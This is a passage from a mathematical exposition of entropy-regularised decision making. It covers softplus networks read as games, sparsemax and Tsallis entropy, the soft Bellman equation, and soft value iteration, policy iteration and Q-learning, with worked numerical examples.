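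The game uses two players to represent the signs of the weights. Max tries to maximize the total payoff, and Min tries to minimize it. Each neuron has one state where Max moves and one where Min moves. After a positive weight the same player moves again, and after a negative weight the other player moves. The payoffs in Min's state are the negatives of those in Max's state at the same neuron, so the state's value is also the negative of Max's. Switching players therefore multiplies the value by −1, as a negative weight should.

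The game starts at the network's output and ends at its input. The final payoffs are the input numbers, with their signs reversed if Min has the turn. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos prove, by induction from the input, that the value of Max's state at each neuron equals the neuron's output. If this holds for one layer, the discounted average over that layer equals the weighted sum Σ Wⱼyⱼ of its outputs yⱼ. Adding the bias gives x, and the best stop-or-continue choice is then worth softplus(x).

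Their example network has two inputs, two middle neurons and one output neuron. The totals at the middle neurons are 7x₁ − 8x₂ + 42 and −x₁ − 2x₂ + 33. The output neuron has weights 2 and −5 and a bias of 7. For inputs of 3 and −3, the middle neurons produce 87 and 36. Max moves first, at the output neuron, where γ is 2 + 5 = 7. If Max continues, Max keeps the turn with probability 2/7, in a state worth 87. With probability 5/7 the turn passes to Min, in a state worth −36. Continuing is therefore worth

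7 + 7 × (2/7 × 87 − 5/7 × 36) = 1.

Stopping is worth 0, so the gap between continuing and stopping is 1 for Max. At τ = 1, Max continues with probability 0.731 and the network outputs 1.3133, as in the first row of the table above. The softplus in the middle neurons makes no visible difference because their totals are far from zero.

As the temperature falls to zero, the softplus network becomes a ReLU network with the same weights, and the entropy bonus in the game vanishes. Both players then stop or continue with certainty. In the example, Max continues and the output is exactly 1. A ReLU network's output is piecewise linear in its inputs. The players' policies are constant within each linear piece, and at the corners some player is indifferent between stopping and continuing. If no weight is negative, Min never gets a turn, and the game reduces to a Markov decision process.

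Min also earns a bonus for randomising, which lowers the payoff to Max. A softplus network can therefore output less than the ReLU network with the same weights, even though a single softplus neuron never outputs less than a ReLU neuron with the same inputs. If both inputs in the example are 11, the total at the second middle neuron is 0 and the ReLU network outputs 69. At τ = 1 that neuron outputs log 2 instead of 0, and its weight of −5 lowers the network's output to about 65.5.

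The game also gives bounds on the output. In the ReLU game, raising a final payoff never lowers any value, so Gaubert and Vlassopoulos can turn a range for each input into a range for the output. The output changes by at most the largest change in any input times the product of the largest γ in each layer. In the example, this product is 15 × 7 = 105, so changing each input by at most 0.01 changes the output by at most 1.05. The same limit holds for softplus because its slope never exceeds 1.

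The correspondence follows from the arithmetic of these networks and holds exactly for any weights, including random ones, so it is not evidence that a trained network plans ahead.

### A quadratic penalty

Other penalties give different policies. Suppose the agent pays (τ/2)‖p‖², where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities. For two actions the objective, apart from Q(second), is

pΔ − (τ/2)[ p² + (1 − p)² ].

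Its derivative, Δ − τ(2p − 1), is zero at

p = 1/2 + Δ/(2τ).

When this number lies outside the interval from 0 to 1, the best p is the nearer endpoint, so the agent takes the better action with probability 1 once |Δ| ≥ τ. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, derive this rule for τ = 1 and call it the "hard" version of the logistic function.

This penalty subtracts τ/2 even when the choice is certain. Adding τ/2 to every score offsets this without changing the policy, and turns the penalty into a bonus of τp(1 − p). The value minus Q(second) is then 0 for Δ ≤ −τ, (Δ + τ)²/(4τ) for Δ between −τ and τ, and Δ for Δ ≥ τ. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* calls this function sparseplus. Its slope is again the choice probability. At τ = 1 the two bonuses compare as follows.

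| Gap | Probability, entropy bonus | Excess, entropy bonus | Probability, quadratic bonus | Excess, quadratic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1 | 0 |

If r is the probability of the worse action, the entropy bonus is infinitely steep at r = 0, so the Gibbs policy never drops an action. The quadratic bonus rises at the rate τ(1 − 2r), which is never more than τ. If the gap between the actions' values is τ or larger, raising r from 0 lowers the expected value by at least as much as it raises the bonus, so the best policy drops the worse action.

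With more than two actions, the quadratic penalty gives the policy Martins and Astudillo call sparsemax. It divides the action values by τ, subtracts a common threshold, and replaces negative results with zero, with the threshold chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. For actions worth 1, 0.8 and 0 at τ = 0.5, the threshold is 1.3 and the probabilities are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, compared with 0.554, 0.371 and 0.075 under the Gibbs policy. Sparsemax has the same zero-temperature limit as the Gibbs policy but reaches it at a positive temperature. In this example, it always takes the first action when τ is 0.2 or less.

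This matters most when there are many poor actions. Suppose one action is worth 1 and 99 others are worth 0. At τ = 0.5 the Gibbs policy takes the good action only 7 per cent of the time, whereas sparsemax always takes it. For this reason, Lee, Choi and Oh (2017) proposed the quadratic bonus for reinforcement learning in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*. They show that for n actions the value with this bonus exceeds the maximum by at most τ(n − 1)/(2n), which is always less than τ/2. The corresponding bound for log-sum-exp, τ log n, grows without limit as n increases.

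### Tsallis entropy and what is special about Shannon's

The usual entropy, named after Claude Shannon, and the quadratic bonus both belong to a family called Tsallis entropy. In the scaling that *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* uses, the member with index q is

( 1 − Σ p(a)^q ) / ( q(q − 1) ).

The Tsallis entropy tends to Shannon entropy as q tends to 1, and at q = 2 it is the quadratic bonus. For q > 1, the marginal reward for adding randomness to a deterministic policy is finite. With two actions it is τ/(q − 1), so the choice becomes certain when the gap between the action values reaches that size. This threshold is 2τ for q = 1.5 and 10τ for q = 1.1. It goes to infinity as q approaches 1 and shrinks towards zero for large q, which is why *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the index as a dial running from dense policies through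 sparse ones to greedy ones.

Values of q between the familiar cases of 1 and 2 may work best in practice. *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, reports that a learning algorithm with a Tsallis bonus converged more stably and earned more reward with q in this range than with q below 1 or above 2. *Convex Regularization in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2020) compared three penalties in a planning algorithm on Atari games and favoured q = 2 over Shannon entropy and a KL penalty. Such comparisons need a separately tuned temperature for each penalty, because the same τ produces much less randomness at q = 2 than at q = 1.

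Tsallis entropies with q below 1 keep every action possible, as Shannon entropy does. The Gibbs policy is more distinctive in that the gap in value between two actions fixes the ratio of their probabilities, whereas under sparsemax it fixes the difference, as long as both probabilities are positive. With actions worth 1 and 0.8 at τ = 0.5, sparsemax gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If a second action worth 1 becomes available, they become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.067. The difference between the first action and the weakest is still 0.4, but their odds change from 7:3 to 7:1. Under the Gibbs policy, the odds stay at about 1.5:1.

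Grouping actions preserves the Gibbs probabilities as well as the value, so an agent can make any choice as a series of two-way choices. With action values of 1, 0.8 and 0 at τ = 0.5, it can first choose between the first action and the other two. The softplus formula gives the other two a combined value of 0.892. This is 0.108 less than the value of the first action, which therefore has a probability of 0.554, as before.

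The quadratic bonus does not allow this. With three tied actions, sparsemax gives each a probability of 1/3. If the agent first decides between the third action and the other two as a pair, the pair is worth τ/4 more than the third action, so the third action gets a probability of 0.375. *Differentiable Dynamic Programming for Structured Prediction and Attention* proves that among separable penalties, which are sums of one function applied to each probability, only multiples of negative Shannon entropy always give the same value whether smoothing is applied step by step or over whole paths at once. With any other separable penalty, the value of a plan can depend on how the designer divides it into steps.

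## The soft Bellman equation: entropy bonuses over many steps

In a Markov decision process, an action's value depends on choices the agent has yet to make. If those choices earn an entropy bonus too, the bonus becomes part of the action values and can change which action is best. The soft value of a state s under a policy π is

V_τ^π(s) = E Σ γᵗ [ R(Sₜ, Aₜ) + τ H(π(· | Sₜ)) ],

where the sum runs over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, … starting from S₀ = s, and E is the average over the agent's lotteries and the random transitions. The soft action value is

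Q_τ^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_τ^π(s′).

Both contain the bonuses for later choices, but only V_τ^π(s) contains the one for the choice in s, so

V_τ^π(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q_τ^π(s, a) + τ H(π(· | s)).

V_τ and Q_τ without the superscript are the values under the best policy.

### Working backwards from the last step

Suppose first that the process ends at time T with a final payoff φ(s). At time T there is nothing left to choose, so V_T = φ. One step earlier, the agent faces a single choice among actions whose values it can compute from φ. The Gibbs policy is the best lottery for that choice, and its score is the log-sum-exp of the action values. This score is the value of the state at time T − 1, which gives the action values at time T − 2, and so on back to the start:

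Q_t(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′),

V_t(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q_t(s, a)/τ).

The agent can optimise one step at a time because its lottery at time t affects the future only through the next state. The agent can still follow the best policy from whichever state it reaches. The weights γP are non-negative, so improving the later policy never lowers an action's current value.

The denominator in the Gibbs formula is exp(V_t(s)/τ), so the optimal policy is

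π_t(a | s) = exp( (Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s)) / τ ).

Belomestny and colleagues call the difference Q − V the soft advantage. It is negative for every action, including the best one, whenever the agent has more than one action. Its average under the policy is −τH(π(· | s)), whereas the ordinary advantage averages to zero.

Gaubert and Vlassopoulos solve their softplus game with this recursion. Its discount factors above 1 cause no problems because the recursion stops after finitely many steps.

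### An example in which the preference reverses

In a two-state example, the discount factor is 0.9 and the temperature is 0.5. In state 1, the agent can stop and receive a reward of 1.1, or continue to state 2 for no immediate reward. In state 2, it chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1.2, and then the process ends.

Without a bonus, the agent would take the 1.2 in state 2. Continuing is then worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so stopping is better by 0.02.

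With the bonus, the value of state 2 is 0.5 × log(1 + exp(2.4)) = 1.243. Continuing is worth 0.9 × 1.243 = 1.119, which is more than 1.1. The agent continues with probability 0.51, and the value of state 1 is 1.456.

The extra value comes entirely from the second choice. In state 2 the agent takes the worthless action 8.3 per cent of the time, so its expected reward there is 1.100 and its bonus is 0.143. After discounting, continuing yields an expected reward of 0.990 and a bonus of 0.129. The agent slightly prefers to continue even though doing so lowers its expected reward by 0.11.

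A bonus on the current choice alone would not have this effect. The agent would compare 1.1 with 1.08 and continue less than half the time at any temperature.

| τ | Value of state 2 | Value of continuing | Probability of continuing | Probability if only the current choice earns a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.200 | 1.080 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 0.25 | 1.202 | 1.082 | 0.482 | 0.480 |
| 0.5 | 1.243 | 1.119 | 0.510 | 0.490 |
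| 1 | 1.463 | 1.317 | 0.554 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 2.075 | 1.867 | 0.595 | 0.498 |

The preference reverses at a temperature of about 0.414, where continuing is worth exactly 1.1. As the temperature rises further, the rewards matter less and the probability of continuing approaches 0.651. Without discounting, it would approach two thirds, the share of drivers who take the shared road in Ziebart and colleagues' road map.

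The agent in this example values later freedom of choice, which the designer may not want. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, describe a case where this preference badly hurts performance. The agent's first action leads to a good state or a bad one. In the good state it picks a number between −1 and 1, and earns 1 if the number lies between −0.1 and 0.1 but loses 20 otherwise. In the bad state it loses 1 whatever it picks.

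For a continuous choice, the entropy of a uniform distribution over an interval is the logarithm of the interval's length. An agent in the good state must stay within an interval of length 0.2, while an agent in the bad state can use the full length of 2. The entropies differ by log 10, or about 2.30, while the rewards differ by only about 2. At a temperature of 1, the bad state therefore has the higher soft value.

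When Zhang and colleagues ran soft actor-critic on this problem, it settled on first actions that lead to the bad state. PPO, a standard algorithm outside the maximum-entropy family, settled on the right ones. More training or exploration would not have helped soft actor-critic, because the bad state scores higher under its objective. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a designer can add such traps to any decision process with continuous actions. The traps can turn the soft-optimal policy in a chosen state into any distribution without changing the ordinary optimal policy.

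The reversal also depends on using an entropy bonus rather than a KL penalty with a uniform reference. The two differ by a constant τ log n, which now arises at every choice, so the number of choices an action leads to matters. With the KL penalty in the two-state example, state 2 is worth 0.897 at τ = 0.5. Continuing is then worth 0.807, and its probability is 0.36 instead of the 0.51 found with the entropy bonus. Unlike the KL penalty, the entropy bonus rewards the agent for prolonging the process. The two lead to the same policy if the process never ends and every state has the same number of actions, because the constants then add up to τ log n/(1 − γ) whatever the agent does.

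### The infinite horizon

A process without a last step gives the recursion nowhere to start. However, the future looks the same from a given state at any time, so V_t and V_{t+1} should be the same function. The recursion then becomes an equation for that function,

V_τ(s) = τ log Σ exp( [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_τ(s′) ] / τ ),

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. This is the soft Bellman equation. It is the ordinary Bellman equation with log-sum-exp in place of the maximum.

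V_τ appears on both sides of the equation, so we need to prove that a solution exists and is unique. Let 𝒯 be the operator that takes any bounded function V on the states and returns the right-hand side with V in place of V_τ. A solution is then a fixed point of 𝒯, a function that 𝒯 leaves unchanged. Because log-sum-exp is monotone, 𝒯 is too, meaning that if V ≥ W in every state, then 𝒯V ≥ 𝒯W in every state.

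Let V and W be any two functions, and let d be their distance in the maximum norm, which is the largest absolute difference between them in any state. The action values computed from V and W then differ by at most γd. Log-sum-exp never enlarges the largest difference between action values, so 𝒯V and 𝒯W also differ by at most γd in any state. The operator 𝒯 is therefore a contraction with factor γ, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point. Applying 𝒯 repeatedly to any starting function produces a sequence that converges to this fixed point, which is the basis of the algorithms in the next section.

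The contraction factor γ is the same as for the ordinary Bellman equation and does not depend on the temperature. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains this by viewing the entropy bonus as a standard way to smooth the maximum, which leaves the contraction intact.

It remains to show that the fixed point is the best achievable value. Nachum and colleagues do this by comparing 𝒯 with the operator 𝒯^π, which uses the lotteries of a fixed policy π instead of the best ones. For any function V, 𝒯V ≥ 𝒯^πV, because no lottery scores more than the log-sum-exp. The fixed point therefore satisfies

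V_τ = 𝒯V_τ ≥ 𝒯^πV_τ.

Since 𝒯^π is also monotone, applying it repeatedly to both sides gives a sequence that never increases. The sequence converges to V_τ^π, so V_τ ≥ V_τ^π for every policy π. If π is the Gibbs policy for Q_τ, the inequalities become equalities, so that policy achieves V_τ. The argument also covers policies that change from step to step, so the agent gains nothing by making its policy depend on time.

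The optimal policy is

π_τ(a | s) = exp( (Q_τ(s, a) − V_τ(s)) / τ ).

No other policy is optimal from every starting state. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for continuous states and actions, with bounded rewards and a KL penalty instead of the entropy bonus.

As an example, take the machine from the background section, which pays 1 for each step the agent stays and 8 for cashing out. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.5, its soft Bellman equation is

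V = 0.5 × log( exp((1 + 0.9V)/0.5) + exp(8/0.5) ).

The solution is V = 10.079, compared with 10 in the ordinary problem. Staying is worth 10.071, and the agent cashes out with probability 0.016 at each step.

### How far the soft value lies above the ordinary one

The ordinary problem has a deterministic optimal policy. An agent that follows this policy in the soft problem earns no entropy bonus and gets value V*, so V_τ is at least V*.

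For an upper bound, split the value of any policy into reward and bonus. The reward part is at most V*. The bonus is at most τ log n at each step, where n is the largest number of actions in any state, and the discounted sum of these bonuses is at most τ log n × (1 + γ + γ² + …). Together the two bounds are

V*(s) ≤ V_τ(s) ≤ V*(s) + τ log n / (1 − γ).

Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective in a form that shows where the last factor comes from. The value of a policy is 1/(1 − γ) times the average of reward plus bonus over the states and actions the agent visits, with later visits counting for less. A bonus of at most τ log n per step therefore adds at most τ log n/(1 − γ) to the value.

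The factor 1/(1 − γ) is large when γ is close to 1. With four actions, τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bonus is at most 0.139 per step but can add up to 13.9. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no ordinary value exceeds 100, so the bonus can be a substantial part of the total. The upper bound is exact when every reward is zero, because the agent then chooses uniformly at random at every step.

The excess is usually much smaller than the bound. For the machine, the bound is 3.47, but the actual excess is 0.079. This is the gap between log-sum-exp and the value of staying, 0.0079, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

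The soft value includes the entropy bonus as well as expected reward. For the machine, the soft value of 10.079 is 9.726 of expected reward plus 0.353 of bonus. The agent collects less reward on average than the ordinary optimum of 10, although its soft value is higher.

### A condition that holds for every action

Taking logarithms in the formula for the optimal policy and rearranging gives

V_τ(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_τ(s′) − τ log π_τ(a | s).

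As in a single choice, an action's value plus τ times its surprise is the same for every action. In the ordinary problem, the sum of reward and discounted future value equals V*(s) for the best actions and is lower for the others.

In 2017 Nachum and colleagues drew attention to this condition, which earlier papers on soft values had not stated for all actions. They also proved the converse, that any V and π that satisfy it for every state and action are the optimal value and policy. Solving the condition for π(a | s) gives exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ). These probabilities must sum to 1, so V(s) is the log-sum-exp of the action values. V therefore solves the soft Bellman equation, whose only solution is the optimal value.

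The condition extends to sequences of actions. With deterministic transitions, applying it at each of k steps and adding up the results with weights 1, γ, γ², … cancels all the values in between:

V_τ(s₀) = Σ γᵗ [ R(sₜ, aₜ) − τ log π_τ(aₜ | sₜ) ] + γᵏ V_τ(sₖ),

where t runs from 0 to k − 1. With random transitions the same equation holds on average. The agent need not have chosen the actions well, or even have chosen them itself. In the two-state example, all three possible paths give the same total, 1.456.

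| Path | Discounted reward | Discounted τ × surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.100 | 0.356 | 1.456 |
| Continue, then take 1.2 | 1.080 | 0.376 | 1.456 |
| Continue, then take 0 | 0 | 1.456 | 1.456 |

The ordinary Bellman equation lacks this property, because the rewards that follow a poor action give little information about the optimal value. Nachum and colleagues used the soft equation's property to build a learning algorithm. It adjusts a policy and a value function until both sides of the soft equation agree along recorded sequences, including those from older policies.

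The condition also shows which rewards could explain a given policy. Solving it for the reward gives

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + τ log π(a | s).

Belomestny and colleagues prove that a reward has optimal policy π exactly when it is given by this formula for some function V. An observer who knows the transitions, the discount factor, the temperature and the whole policy therefore still needs one number for each state, V(s), to determine the reward. The simplest choice is V = 0, which gives R(s, a) = τ log π(a | s).

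All these rewards differ from one another by potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of the state. The discounted terms cancel when summed along any path, apart from −Φ at the starting state. The agent cannot change that term, so its best policy stays the same. Jeon and colleagues prove this for other policy penalties as well as for entropy.

### Adding up whole paths

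If transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, the soft value has an explicit formula. Let s′ be the state that action a leads to. With γ = 1, dividing the soft Bellman equation by τ and exponentiating gives

exp(V_τ(s)/τ) = Σ exp(R(s, a)/τ) exp(V_τ(s′)/τ).

This equation is linear in exp(V_τ/τ), like the one Todorov obtained for his KL-penalised controller. Replacing exp(V_τ(s′)/τ) by the same formula for s′, and repeating this until the process ends with value zero, multiplies the factors along each path and adds up the paths:

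V_τ(s) = τ log Σ exp(return/τ).

The sum runs over all paths from s to the end, and a path's return is the sum of its rewards. The soft value of s is the log-sum-exp of these returns, as if the agent chose among whole paths at once. A path's probability is the product of its action probabilities. The intermediate values cancel again in this product, leaving exp((return − V_τ(s))/τ).

Without discounting, the three paths in the two-state example have returns of 1.1, 1.2 and 0. At τ = 0.5 the value of state 1 is 1.523, and the paths have probabilities of 0.43, 0.52 and 0.05.

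If the process contains loops, the sum covers infinitely many paths and may be infinite. For example, if a state has two actions that give zero reward and lead back to it, the agent can stay there forever, choosing evenly between them and collecting an entropy bonus of τ log 2 at every step. The formula is valid only if such loops carry enough negative reward to keep the sum finite.

The formula fails under discounting because exp(γV_τ/τ) is a power of exp(V_τ/τ), which makes the equation nonlinear. With γ = 0.9, the paths through state 2 have discounted returns of 1.08 and 0. If path probabilities depended only on these returns, the odds between the two paths would be exp(1.08/0.5), or 8.7 to 1. But an agent already in state 2 compares 1.2 with 0, without the discount, so the actual odds are exp(1.2/0.5), or 11 to 1. The formula also fails when transitions are random, because a sum over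 paths treats random outcomes as if the agent had chosen them. The same problem arises in the derivation from probabilistic inference.

Text generation by a language model satisfies the conditions. The state is the text so far, an action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the next state follows with certainty. The penalty is normally a KL divergence from a reference model, so each path also carries its probability under that model. In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, a 2026 paper on training such models, the formula becomes

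V_τ(s) = τ log E_ref[ exp(return/τ) ],

where E_ref averages over the ways the reference model might complete the text. The optimal probabilities for single tokens multiply to a Gibbs distribution over whole responses. A trainer can thus treat a response as one choice among a vast number of alternatives or as a long series of small choices, and the optimal policy is the same.

This value differs from the average score of the completions, as *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) also notes for a similar recursion for choosing tokens. For example, if a partial text has two equally likely completions under the reference model, with scores of 0 and 1, their average score is 0.5. At τ = 0.25, the soft value is 0.831 because the agent can steer towards the better completion.

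Training methods for language models have also returned to the step-by-step equation. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) uses a model's logits (the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities) as soft action values. It absorbs the KL penalty into the reward as a handicap on each token, as in the single-choice case. *ShiQ* (2025) derives its method from a soft Bellman equation with a reference policy, and notes that the equation extends easily to random transitions.

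### When there is no discounting

In a process that never ends, undiscounted rewards usually add up to infinity. A common alternative is to maximise the long-run average of reward plus bonus per step. If ρ is the best achievable average, the soft Bellman equation becomes

ρ + Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) lse(Q(s′, ·)),

where lse(Q(s′, ·)) is the log-sum-exp of the action values in s′. These values are only relative. Adding the same constant to all of them adds it to both sides, so the equation determines Q only up to a constant. The policy depends only on differences and is unaffected.

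The contraction proof for the discounted equation fails when γ = 1, because two functions that differ by a constant still differ by the same constant after the operator acts on them. Akbaş and colleagues therefore measure the distance between two functions by the span of their difference, its largest entry minus its smallest, which doesn't change when a constant is added to either function.

They also need an assumption to replace discounting. There must be non-negative numbers ν(s′), with a sum ε between 0 and 1, such that P(s′ | s, a) ≥ ν(s′) for all s, a and s′. At each step, the next state then has probability ε of being drawn from the same fixed distribution, whatever the current state and action, so an early choice has a fading influence on later states.

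Let L be the operator that takes Q to the right-hand side of the equation. For two functions Q and Q′, let D(s′) be the difference between their log-sum-exps in state s′. The rewards cancel, so LQ − LQ′ is the average of D under the transition probabilities. Splitting P into ν and the remainder gives

(LQ − LQ′)(s, a) = Σ ν(s′) D(s′) + Σ [ P(s′ | s, a) − ν(s′) ] D(s′).

The first sum is the same for every state and action, so it does not affect the span. The weights in the second sum are non-negative and add up to 1 − ε, so that sum lies between (1 − ε) min D and (1 − ε) max D. The span of LQ − LQ′ is therefore at most 1 − ε times the span of D. Finally, because log-sum-exp is monotone and shift-equivariant, D never leaves the range between the smallest and largest entries of Q − Q′. Hence

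span(LQ − LQ′) ≤ (1 − ε) span(Q − Q′).

The operator is a contraction in the span with factor 1 − ε, which is again the same as for the hard maximum and independent of the temperature. Fixing Q at zero for one state and action removes the free constant and leaves exactly one solution. An algorithm based on L does not require ν, which appears only in the proof.

For example, suppose one state gives a reward of 1 per step and another gives 0. From either state, the agent can aim for either one, and it reaches its target with probability 0.9. Whatever the agent does, each state comes next with probability at least 0.1, so ε is 0.2 and the contraction factor is 0.8. Both states offer the same options, so the rewarding state is worth 1 more. Aiming for it is therefore better by 0.8, and at τ = 0.5 the agent does so with probability 0.832. The agent spends 76.6 per cent of its time in the rewarding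 state and earns an average bonus of 0.226 per step, so ρ is 0.992. The best average without a bonus is 0.9. In general, the bonus raises the average by at most τ log n, with no factor of 1/(1 − γ), because ρ is an average per step.

The assumption on ν fails whenever two actions lead with certainty to different states, so it excludes most of the deterministic processes for which the path formula works. It is sufficient but not necessary for the average-reward equation to have a solution.

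Akbaş and colleagues use the result to study mean-field games, which model a large population through one typical agent. The agent's rewards and transitions depend on how the population is distributed over the states, and in equilibrium the agent's best policy reproduces that distribution. With a hard maximum, the best policy can jump as the population changes, so repeatedly updating the policy and the population may never converge. The entropy bonus removes the jumps. Akbaş and colleagues prove that the updates converge to a unique population distribution if the temperature is high enough and the transition probabilities vary little enough with the state, the action and the population. At such a high temperature, however, the equilibrium can be far from that of the game without a bonus.

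## Solving the equation, and an average that fails

The soft Bellman equation rarely has a closed-form solution, so agents approximate it step by step. An agent that knows the rewards and transition probabilities can improve a set of values or a policy, and one that knows neither can learn from experience.

### Soft value iteration

Soft value iteration needs the rewards, the transition probabilities, γ, τ and any starting guess V₀. Each round computes the action values that follow from the current guess and replaces the guess with their log-sum-exp:

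V_{k+1}(s) = τ log Σ exp( [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_k(s′) ] / τ ).

This update is the contraction 𝒯 from the previous section, so each round multiplies the largest error in any state by at most γ. For the machine that pays 1 for staying and 8 for cashing out, with γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.5, a starting guess of zero is wrong by 10.079. After 66 rounds the error must be below 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the same reduction could take about ten times as many rounds.

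The agent cannot measure its error directly, but it can bound the error using how much the last round changed the values. If no value changed by more than δ, the new values are within γδ/(1 − γ) of the solution. With γ = 0.9, that bound is 9δ.

At low temperatures the program has to subtract the largest action value before taking exponentials and add it back at the end. At τ = 0.01 the machine's action values of about 10 and 8 give exponents of 1000 and 800, and both exponentials overflow. After the subtraction the exponents are 0 and −200, and any term that underflows to zero is too small to matter.

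### Soft policy iteration

Soft policy iteration starts from a policy π instead of a guess at the values. Each round first evaluates π, computing Q_τ^π by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. It then replaces π with π′, the Gibbs policy for Q_τ^π.

The identity for a single choice proves that π′ is at least as good as π. With the action values Q_τ^π, the lottery π(· | s) scores V_τ^π(s), which falls short of the best score by τ KL(π‖π′). An agent that follows π′ for one step and π afterwards therefore gains exactly that amount:

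𝒯^π′ V_τ^π = V_τ^π + τ KL(π‖π′) ≥ V_τ^π.

Since 𝒯^π′ is monotone, applying it again never lowers a value, and repeated application converges to V_τ^π′. So V_τ^π′ ≥ V_τ^π in every state. The total improvement is the discounted sum of the one-step gains along the paths that π′ produces:

V_τ^π′(s) − V_τ^π(s) = τ E Σ γᵗ KL( π(· | Sₜ) ‖ π′(· | Sₜ) ).

The policies also converge to the optimum. Because π′ is the best lottery for the current action values, 𝒯^π′V_τ^π equals 𝒯V_τ^π, the result of one round of value iteration. Following π′ permanently gives at least that value, so each step again multiplies the error by at most γ. The error usually shrinks much faster, as it does in the machine example when both methods start from the value of choosing uniformly.

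| Round | Soft value iteration | Soft policy iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.812 | 8.812 |
| 1 | 9.003 | 9.676 |
| 2 | 9.155 | 10.054 |
| 3 | 9.280 | 10.079 |

Value iteration takes more than 50 rounds to come within 0.001 of the solution, while policy iteration takes three. Each round of policy iteration requires more computation, however, because it solves the linear equations.

Soft actor-critic is an approximate form of soft policy iteration. One neural network, the critic, estimates the action values of the current policy, and another, the actor, is trained towards the corresponding Gibbs policy. Soft Q-learning updates its action values directly from the log-sum-exp equation. *The Point to Which Soft Actor-Critic Converges* (Ma, 2023) proves that the exact versions of the two methods have the same limit, and extends the argument to a KL penalty.

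### Learning from experience

An agent that doesn't know the rewards or transition probabilities can use soft Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a). After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the agent updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ lse(Q(s′, ·)) − Q(s, a) ].

The step size α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. Averaged over the possible next states, the update moves Q(s, a) towards the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation for action values. It matters that the table holds action values because the average over next states is outside the log-sum-exp in their equation, so a single observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side. In the equation for V, the average is inside, and because log-sum-exp is convex, replacing it with a single random outcome would overestimate the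 value on average.

The estimates converge with probability 1 if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes for each state-action pair meet two conditions. Their sum must be infinite, so that the agent can correct any initial error, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise dies out. A step size of 1/k on the k-th visit to a pair satisfies both. While it learns, the agent may follow any policy that explores enough, even one quite unlike the Gibbs policy.

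Many agents cannot observe the full state and rely on a summary of what they have seen, such as the last few observations. Sinha and colleagues proved in 2025 that regularised Q-learning still converges if the agent explores with a fixed policy that keeps trying every action with every summary. It converges to the solution of an artificial decision process whose states are the summaries. The rewards and transitions of this process are averages over the true states that occur with each summary, weighted by how often the agent encounters them while exploring.

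The answer therefore depends on how the agent explored. Suppose an action earns 1 in one state and 0 in another, and the agent can't tell the two apart. If exploration puts it in the first state 80 per cent of the time, it learns a reward of 0.8 for the action. If the split is even, it learns 0.5. When the agent switches to the policy it has learned, the proportions may change and make the learned values wrong. Regularised Q-learning does have one advantage when the agent can't distinguish between states, which is that it ends with a random policy, and this can do better than the deterministic policy that ordinary Q-learning produces.

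### What the bonus does for speed

The entropy bonus leaves the contraction factor at γ, so it does not make value iteration faster in the worst case. It makes more difference to methods that follow gradients. Natural policy gradient is one of these, and it measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change. When the policy is a full table of probabilities, each step has a simple form:

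π_new(a | s) ∝ π(a | s)^(1 − w) × exp( w Q_τ^π(s, a)/τ ),

where the weight w is proportional to the step size η times the temperature. At w = 1 the old policy drops out and the step is a round of soft policy iteration. Smaller weights move the policy only part of the way.

With the bonus, the error relative to the soft optimum falls as exp(−τηk) over k steps, and the designer controls this rate through the temperature τ. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, show that without the bonus the error falls as exp(−Δηk), up to polynomial factors. Δ depends on the problem and is small when some suboptimal action is almost as good as the best one, so the bonus helps most in that case.

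That comparison is between two different targets, because the soft optimum yields less reward than the ordinary one. A designer who wants the ordinary optimum has to lower the temperature, which slows the method down. Müller and Cayci balance the two sources of error and get a total error that falls exponentially in the square root of k, whereas earlier analyses guaranteed only about (log k)/k. In the long run, the new rate is slower than the one they prove without an entropy bonus, so speed is a poor reason to add entropy when the problem is small and the gradients are exact.

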